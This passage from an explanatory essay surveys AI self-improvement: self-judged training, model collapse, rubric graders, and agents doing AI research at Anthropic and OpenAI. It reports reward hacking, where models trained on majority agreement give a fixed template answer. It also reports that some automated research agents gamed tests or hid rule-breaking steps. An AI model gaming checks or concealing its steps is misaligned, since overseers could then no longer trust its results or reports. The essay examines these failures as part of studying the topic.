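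It is hard to say how much of the route Alpöge supplied. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. For example, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested how long to make a chain of steps called theta lifts. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed when asked to try the Riemann hypothesis, but found a new partial result. Either Alpöge's guidance or a better model could explain the difference between August and November.

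The larger gap in the evidence is how Anthropic trained the model. The Lean community's statement covers only the proof, and the reports of Alpöge's work with Claude describe the mathematics. If the model practised on millions of Lean problems, the commenter underestimated automatic checking. If it learned mostly from problems with numerical answers, the commenter underestimated how far that practice carries over to harder work. In either case, the hardest answer that people can write down did not limit what the model could learn to do.

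The Riemann proof may eventually help with the dispute over new abilities as well. On October 6, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that this earlier proof combined many ideas people had "toyed with" but never put together, as one would expect if the model had become much more reliable at using ideas it already had. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof was different, but mathematicians have only begun to study it.

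These proofs contain a lot of mathematics but not much text. Together, the two libraries have 30 million lines, more than 11 times as many as Mathlib. At 15 tokens a line, that is about 450 million tokens, or 0.003% of what the K2 team used to pre-train its largest model. They would hardly matter as ordinary training text, so their value would come from the checked steps and from the problems they provide for new attempts.

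The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) raises the possibility that the ability will not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, leaving models that can prove great theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be true, because tasks like planning a wedding have no definite test.

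Yudkowsky's version still leaves out how much time and money a test takes. Lean and Python can check thousands of attempts quickly and cheaply, but a biologist may need months to test one prediction. At $10,000 per experiment, checking the 16,000 attempts in the example would cost $160 million per round.

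## Learning from self-made data without an outside check

If checking an answer costs $10,000, or no check exists, a developer can have the model judge its own attempts, which is called closed-loop self-improvement. The commenter who questioned Gwern's plan thought this could never take a model beyond what it already knew. In experiments, models have improved by judging themselves, but usually by less than when their attempts are checked against known correct answers, and they have tended to stop improving after a few rounds.

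### Why a model's own judgment might help

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are the same kind. If Ann is a knight, then Ben is a knave and his statement is false, which fits the rules. If Ann is a knave, then Ben is a knight who has made a false statement, which the rules don't allow. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. With eight people there are 256 possible combinations, but checking a proposed one takes only eight steps, one for each person's statement.

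*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about finding a path through a network. A program can check a proposed path by confirming that each link exists, and it can check all the links at once, but finding the path can take much more computing. A model may therefore recognise good solutions to problems it usually gets wrong.

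A developer can also train a model without an answer key by having it attempt each problem many times and using its most common answer. Suppose the model gets the right answer 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. In 20 attempts, the right answer will appear about eight times and each wrong answer about twice at most, so the most common answer is nearly always right. But if the error is systematic, and the model makes the same mistake half the time, that mistake will usually be the most common answer and training will reinforce it.

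### What processing can and cannot add

The commenter's objection has a precise form in information theory, called the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the facts about the world, *Y* the model's weights and *Z* the text that the model writes. The text depends on the world only through the weights, so

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The model's text can't contain more about the world than its weights already do. In the words of *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

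The usual reply is that the theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For example, 8,633 is the product of the primes 89 and 97. Stating these factors adds no information in the theorem's sense, because the number already determines them, but it still helps anyone who hasn't worked them out.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop this reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point out that AlphaZero's practice games follow from the rules of the game and a short training program, so the standard theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. To measure what it did learn, they define "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the model's prediction error, plotted over training, and its final error. Random digits score close to zero because the error never falls, and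 very repetitive text scores low because the error falls almost at once.

Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure in the data will help with any particular task. Measuring epiplexity also wouldn't distinguish a true theory from an elaborate mistake.

The objection and the reply apply to different kinds of knowledge. Computation can draw out the consequences of what a model has already learned, which covers most of mathematics and much of programming. It can't show whether an untested drug shrinks tumours, or what happened last week. Applied to mathematics, the inequality would also imply that Lean's verdicts add no information, because they follow from axioms already in the model's training data. Those verdicts are still useful because they are correct, so what matters in practice is how often a model's own judgments are wrong.

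### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses by judging itself. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 models Knights and Knaves puzzles without the answers. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were "right" and as wrong if at least 60% were "wrong". The researchers discarded the rest, then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had judged right.

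They also tried three more elaborate versions. In one, the model criticised its failed solutions and revised them. In another, it repeated the whole process for three rounds. The third had two stages, first with puzzles about two or three people and then with puzzles about four or five. The other versions trained only on the smaller puzzles. These are the results for the model with 4 billion weights:

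| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Self-judged, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Self-judged, with revision | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Self-judged, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-judged, two stages | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
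| True answers, two stages | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Over two stages, the model gained 13.8 points with self-judging and 22.3 with true answers. It averaged 53.3% with self-judging in the first stage and true answers only in the second, but reached at most 48.0% in the reverse order. A developer with a limited supply of true answers should therefore save them for the harder problems.

The self-judged gains are surprisingly large given how poor the judge was. Qi and colleagues showed the untrained model 50 right solutions and 50 wrong ones, and it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Even this slight preference helps, because if 62% of its solutions to easy puzzles are right, as in the table, about 67% of those it accepts will be right. After one round of training, the model accepted 31 right solutions and only 9 wrong ones, so its judgment had improved too.

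The model with 1 billion weights showed almost no preference for right solutions, accepting 16 right and 15 wrong. Self-judging raised its average from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and lowered it when the threshold for accepting a verdict was looser. Using true answers instead raised the average to 12.5%.

The model with 12 billion weights came much closer to closing the gap. It rose from 47.5% to 52.8% by revising its own solutions, against 53.6% with true answers, a difference within the variation between test runs. However, the comparison is with a single round of true answers, and the smaller model gained another 6.7 points from a second stage. A 12-billion-weight model given both stages might pull further ahead of self-judging. Size is also not the only factor, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights rose only from 17.3% to 19.4%, while true answers took it to 30.6%.

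Self-judging mostly made the models more likely to reach solutions they could already find. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 44.1% with one attempt, but only from 78.0% to 78.8% with 32 attempts.

The gains were smaller outside these puzzles. The researchers had the same model judge itself on 20,000 prompts from a general reasoning collection, some of which asked for proofs or scientific explanations. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables. The score fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on school arithmetic. Doubling the prompts to 40,000 brought little further improvement and lowered some scores.

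Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on the open-ended prompts, though they couldn't separate this from other differences between the two experiments. The model also had less room to improve, since it could already solve most of the test problems.

### Several models instead of one

A model judging its own solutions is likely to miss the mistakes it made, so another model may judge them better. Feng and colleagues tested this with three small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. One model scored another's solutions by the probability it assigned to them, and the researchers measured how much accuracy improved when the judge picked the best of several attempts. For most models, the most helpful judge was one of the other two.

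Their training method doesn't use an explicit judge. The models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer becomes the group's. For each earlier answer *y*ᵢ, the method calculates how much that answer raises the probability that its author gives to the group's answer *y*:

*r*ᵢ = log *p*(*y* | question, *y*ᵢ) − log *p*(*y* | question).

A model gets a small update if its answer already points to the group's answer, and a large one if it doesn't. Over five passes through the questions, reshuffled each time, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics tests. Two Llama models of different sizes also improved together, so the weaker model wasn't just copying the stronger one.

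Each model trains on its own answer, and the formula gives the most weight to answers that disagree with the group's. Feng and colleagues say this pushes a model towards the group, but it is hard to see how training on a dissenting answer would do that. The last model does train on the group's answer, and reshuffling gives different models that role, so this may account for much of the gain. The models also trained on the test questions, without the answers, so the results don't show how well the improvement would carry over to new questions.

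### Making more of the same text

These experiments all started from finished models. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) asked whether a model could also improve pre-training, where it gets most of its knowledge. Yang excluded text from any stronger model, because copying one would make improvement trivial.

Synthetic bootstrapped pre-training starts with a model trained on a fixed collection of documents. A program finds pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and computer code that implements its idea. The model then learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, it writes new documents based on ones throughout the collection, and a fresh model trains on both the real and synthetic documents. In one example, given a forum post asking about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso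 machines and beans.

Ordinary pre-training treats each document separately and so misses the connections between them. To write document *d*₂ from document *d*₁, the model has to work out the idea *c* that they share:

*P*(*d*₂ | *d*₁) = ∫ *P*(*d*₂ | *c*) *P*(*c* | *d*₁) d*c*.

The connections were in the collection all along, so this is the kind of gain that Finzi and colleagues would expect.

Yang compared the method with two alternatives that used the same amount of training. One repeated the real documents 20 times, and the other had many more real documents. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests:

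| Model and training budget | Repeating real text | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text | Share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% |
| 3 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 48% |
| 6 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% |

"More real text" means 20 times as many distinct tokens in the first row. In the other rows it means nearly ten times as many, because Yang ran out of documents. The method first appeared in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) with the smaller model, and the thesis adds the larger one.

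The rising share in the last column is encouraging, but the results are less so on a more direct measure, how well the model predicts unseen text. Yang calls this the most basic measure of a model's ability. On unseen web pages, synthetic text improved predictions about half as much as more real text did in the smallest experiment, but only 17% and 29% as much in the two larger ones.

The synthetic documents were also less accurate. In the smallest experiment, 15.1% contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The error rate fell to 6.5% with the largest model. Yang also had some outside help, using a small separate model to find the related documents. The process ran for only one round, and at least 62.5% of the training in every experiment used real text.

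### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models got steadily worse when each generation was trained on text generated by the one before. They called this model collapse.

One reason is that rare things disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a particular rare disease. If a model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, the successor can't learn about the disease from them, and later generations can't recover the information. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two other sources of error: a model can't represent its training data exactly, and training doesn't find the best possible weights. Errors from all three sources accumulate with each generation.

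Larger samples help only to a limited extent. For a simple statistical model trained only on its predecessor's output, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a lower bound on the damage that depends on the square of the number of generations, divided by the sample size. By that bound, a sample 100 times larger allows at most ten times as many generations for the same damage.

Keeping the original documents changes the result, because every generation then sees the rare disease again. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. How much real data is enough remains in dispute. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images, and found that errors kept building up when a tenth of each round's data was fresh and real. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*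 (2025) cites work arguing that adding synthetic data to an ever-growing collection only delays collapse, and other work proving that training stays stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data stays high.

The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, Yang's smallest experiment could count as a collapse, because the model scored 50.0% with synthetic text and 53.2% with more real text. But synthetic text still did better than repeating the real text, which scored 47.7%, and that is the relevant comparison for a developer who has run out of documents.

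Collapse is therefore a poor argument against how developers use synthetic data today, because they keep their real documents and many of them discard bad output. It is a much better argument against a loop that runs for many generations on its own. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system needs to be purely closed. It also concludes that nobody has established how little outside data or checking is enough.

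### Essays, strategies and model graders

An essay or a business strategy has no answer key, and a program can't check it. People can grade it, but they are slow and expensive. In their survey of self-improvement, Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may stop being informative once a model is about as good as the people grading it.

A model can also grade the work against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for a history essay might give three points for a clear thesis, three for evidence, two for answering an objection and two for readable prose. This replaces one difficult judgment with several easier ones. If a historian wrote the rubric, it also adds some outside input to the training and may contain knowledge that the model lacks.

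A rubric can reward work that only looks good, though. An essay with invented quotations could earn full marks for evidence unless the grader looks them up. A grader can check whether a plan for entering a new market covers costs and competitors, but the company won't know for years whether the plan works.

The clearest evidence that training exploits weak graders comes from problems with known answers, where researchers can compare the grades with the truth. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes earlier work in which models, after long training to agree with their own majority answers, learned to ignore the question and give the same template answer every time. This earned the highest possible reward because identical answers agree perfectly.

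Training can go wrong even without such an obvious trick. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites research by Tan and colleagues on rewards that depend on a model's confidence. These rewards systematically scored confident mistakes too highly, so training reinforced the errors the model was least likely to detect. A separate grader has different weights, but it may still make the same mistakes if both models learned from similar text.

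The grader's instructions also affect its accuracy. When Qi and colleagues asked the 27-billion-weight Gemma to judge puzzle solutions, it was right 68% of the time with instructions written for the puzzles and 90% with a more general set. They could discover this only because they knew the answers. With essays, a developer would need human readers to find out which instructions worked better.

Rising rubric scores are therefore weak evidence of better essays. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out that detecting this kind of failure requires a viewpoint outside the loop's own criteria. A developer could have independent readers compare essays from before and after training without knowing which were which. If they preferred the later essays as strongly as the grader did, the improvement would probably be real. The readers would need to judge only a sample of the essays.

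### What it would take for the loop to continue

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a loop for much longer than most. They used R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them. The most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction *p* of the attempts agree with it, the question earns a reward of

1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

less a penalty if it is too similar to other questions. The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. This keeps the questions challenging, but it also favours questions on which the most common answer is fairly likely to be wrong.

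Accuracy on separate mathematics problems peaked in round 4 of 15 and began to decline in round 9. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on the text from each round and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. The difference had fallen to zero by round 3, so the loop had stopped producing anything new just before accuracy peaked. They used this measurement to give unfamiliar text more weight in training and to stop the loop once two rounds in a row added little.

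That makes it a useful warning signal, but text can be unfamiliar because it is wrong. Stopping before a model gets worse also doesn't keep it improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed the wider evidence and found that current self-improvement consistently levels off and that models' checks on their own work are fragile.

For the gains to continue, the model has to get better at judging as well as solving. Qi and colleagues saw this happen over one round in the 4-billion-weight model. Feng and colleagues assume it in their mathematical model of several models training together. The strength of the group's judgment, *v*, grows at a rate proportional to (1 − *v*)*s*, where *s* is the ability of the group's best member. As long as *s* is above zero, *v* keeps rising towards 1, and the equations imply that every model eventually becomes perfect. But in their experiments,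 the gains levelled off within five passes.

Better judgment may not be enough on its own. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) looked for compounding, where gains accelerate or the model solves problems that were out of reach. In a small experiment with an exact checker, self-training only made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

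A convincing test of compounding would start with problems that a model fails 10,000 times each, which puts its chance of solving any one of them below about 3 in 10,000 per attempt. The model would then train for dozens of rounds on its own problems, solutions and judgments, without an answer key, a stronger teacher or new human text. Researchers would know the true answers but use them only to score the model. The test would show that an unaided loop can keep improving a model if the model learned to solve many of those problems within a few attempts, and kept solving more of them long after the ninth round, when R-Zero's accuracy was already falling.

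## Agents that do the research for the next model

When R-Zero stopped improving, Wang and colleagues worked out why and changed how it trained. They formed a hypothesis, wrote code, ran experiments and interpreted the results. AI companies now give much of this kind of work to agents. A model can therefore help build its successor by doing research as well as by producing transcripts to train it on.

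A transcript is useful only if a later model trains on it. But if an agent finds a fault that leaves a fifth of the company's chips idle during training, every later model benefits, even if nobody keeps the transcript.

Agents that do AI research make it harder to say what reasoning models are mainly for. They are doing agent work, since somebody sets a task and they use tools to finish it, but they do it for their own developer, to produce a better model. Like making training data, this work earns no revenue directly. Gwern had suggested that OpenAI might hand its remaining research problems to the AI. If OpenAI planned to do so, it would have another reason to use its best model in-house, even if old transcripts were nearly worthless to new models.

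### A weaker model fixes a stronger one

Sometimes the agent's job is to make the training data. In August 2026, Anthropic described asking Claude Sonnet 5 to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, behave better. The early version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's training for this purpose. Sonnet could read published research, propose ideas, create training examples, test the results and try again.

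In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ideas. The best was a training method that used about 2,400 examples, according to Digital Trends. This method brought the early Opus close to the released version on the ten behaviour problems that Anthropic was testing. The wider project covered faults such as deception and agreeing too readily with users.

Sonnet built the examples from simple templates and public datasets, so this was not distillation. It contributed by running experiments to find which examples worked. This partly answers the objection that a model can't take training beyond its existing knowledge, because each test gave Sonnet a result it could not have predicted reliably.

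Anthropic calculated that the method was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure. This figure probably overstates the method's advantage, since the usual procedure presumably has to prepare a model for far more than ten tests. Sonnet was also catching up with a standard that Anthropic's staff had already reached. A model that behaved better than any that people had trained would have been stronger evidence of self-improvement.

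Anthropic monitored 1,601 automated research runs and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Some agents tried to game the tests or hide steps that broke the rules. Even a low rate matters because researchers usually try many things and keep whatever scores best. If a company ran 50 projects with this rate of cheating, there would be about a 71% chance of cheating in at least one, and a run that games the test is more likely than an honest one to score highest. The company might then build a fake improvement into its next model.

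Agents had more freedom in an earlier experiment, which Anthropic published in April and discussed again in June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each solution as

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a solution that reached 70% would have closed half the gap.

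Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 hours of work, perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people had. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Code, experiments and judgement at Anthropic

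In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that eight times as much code still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. Under a standard formula from economics, if coding makes up a share *a* of research and the rest of the work goes no faster, output rises by a factor of 8ᵃ. That factor is 2 if coding is a third of research, but only about 1.5 if it is a fifth.

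Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model, and the program must still pass its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows a large improvement at running experiments towards a fixed goal.

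Choosing the goal takes judgement, which is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

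However, the researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models would therefore be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but a poor substitute for one whose work is going well.

Later figures suggest that Anthropic soon trusted Claude with more. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Leading means doing a task from start to finish under supervision. Including tasks on which Claude collaborated with people, the share was over 90%. These percentages don't measure how important the tasks were.

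### Which research tasks agents can finish

OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents can and can't do. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of task:

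| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and environments appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

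Building environments matters most to the argument about training data, because agents practise in them. A 29% success rate may be good enough if the developer can easily detect the failures, but it is less useful if an engineer has to read every attempt to find out whether it worked. The K2 team's agents often wrote worthless graders, yet the team still got 38,000 good tasks by discarding the bad ones.

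OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement, or started giving them harder tasks, which would hide some of it.

Agents also need human help to succeed at many tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked, but very little of their output was high-level planning.

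People also came up with most of the ideas. When OpenAI's researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some pre-training researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of these researchers came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

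OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. These answers give a rough estimate of how much the agents raise output. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, and output is proportional to headcount, the agents multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4. Both factors would be smaller if the last few people or chips added less than the first.

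The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues. Still, it was about what agents are worth to a whole team, which tracks research progress more closely than the amount of code each person writes.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. In return for access, it let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public.

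METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

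The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI's share of total progress would be smaller. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI contributed 0.72, or 38% of the current pace. Everything else, including people's work and computing power, contributed the other 62%.

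Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. Those who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People often overestimate such gains, but even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a doubling of progress. If agents speed up a share *a* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole process speeds up by

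1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a computer. If *k* is 12 and *a* is 55%, the whole process goes about twice as fast. The remaining 45% could include waiting for experiments and deciding which results to trust. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### More labour or better data?

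METR's public figures do not separate the effect of agents' labour from that of better training data. They include no estimate of how much AI contributed to each stage of training, and Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but better methods or better data could have.

It may not be possible to draw a sharp line between agents' research labour and the training data they produce. If an agent builds an environment that makes reinforcement learning more effective, its labour caused the improvement, but the new model improved by practising in the environment. Sonnet's 2,400 examples are a similar case. A developer could at least measure how much an old model's transcripts add by training one copy of a new model without them. To measure how much the old model's research labour adds,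 the developer would have to take agents away from some research teams for months.

Epoch AI has found a different explanation for much of the industry's acceleration. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, and separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

This could also affect METR's comparison. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, came out in February 2025, so more than half of METR's baseline period came before it. A one-time shift to a faster trend would make the period after October 2025 look like an acceleration even if agents' research contributed nothing. That would support Gwern's emphasis on training data, since reasoning models learn from their own rollouts. However, a one-time shift can't explain why Anthropic's staff now find agents so much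 more useful than they did a few months ago.

Outsiders can't settle this from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing the causes would show other companies how to go faster.

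That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic's earlier public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, Brinsa reports, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low.

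### Will the acceleration continue?

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year, as quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic says this research may not require great originality, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at much of that.

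METR's staff also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But they were not confident in this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more information.

Even if agents take over more research, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. As a simple example, suppose each new model lets a company do *s* times as much research per month, but the next improvement of the same size takes *h* times as much research. Each generation then takes *h*/*s* times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if *s* is greater than *h*.

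If *s* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, the generations take 12 months, 9 months, and then just under 7, and any number of them would fit into four years. If *h* is 2.5, they take 12 months, 15 months, and then almost 19, so progress slows even though the amount of research doubles each time. An acceleration over one year doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubts that extra research labour can produce runaway progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the example, more agents on the same number of chips would raise *s* only a little. Evidence from inside the companies gives this some support. To keep their agents, OpenAI's staff would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power, which suggests that computing power is scarcer. Anthropic's staff already have far more new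 ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue.

The usual reply is that agents can also make experiments use less compute, or choose better ones. Mythos Preview did the former when it sped up a training program 52-fold, although the program trained only a small model. If agents could predict which experiments were likely to fail, researchers could learn more with the same chips. Erdil's argument is strongest if the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the final training run, because small tests would then be a poor guide.

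Other doubters question whether AI caused much of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on other inputs. Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors, which fits METR's lower figure for all developers.

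OpenAI's results also look less dramatic. On its version of the Epoch index, the best models have been improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates since late 2024. The periods overlap, though, and the two versions of the index may not match exactly.

The doubters have good reasons to question the size of the speed-up, but their evidence comes from agents that still leave much of the research to people. In the earlier Amdahl's law example, making the assisted 55% of the work infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2. But if agents could speed up 80% of the work 12-fold, progress would be 3.75 times as fast. Most of the further gain would therefore have to come from agents taking on tasks that people still do, such as deciding what to try next. An OpenAI pre-training researcher still felt better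 than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last long.

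## Where the computing power goes

Research agents, customers and training runs all need the same chips, so a developer's spending might show which use it puts first. Ord's formula for a model's lifetime compute, from the essay for Forethought, gives a starting point, because it shows when training a model costs less than having it think for longer:

*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*(post-training) + *dNI*

As before, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of pre-training tokens, *d* is the number of questions users ask, and *I* is the number of tokens per answer.

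### When it pays to train an ability in

A developer that wants better answers can pre-train a larger model once or have its current model produce longer reasoning for every question. At some number of questions, the two options use the same total computing power.

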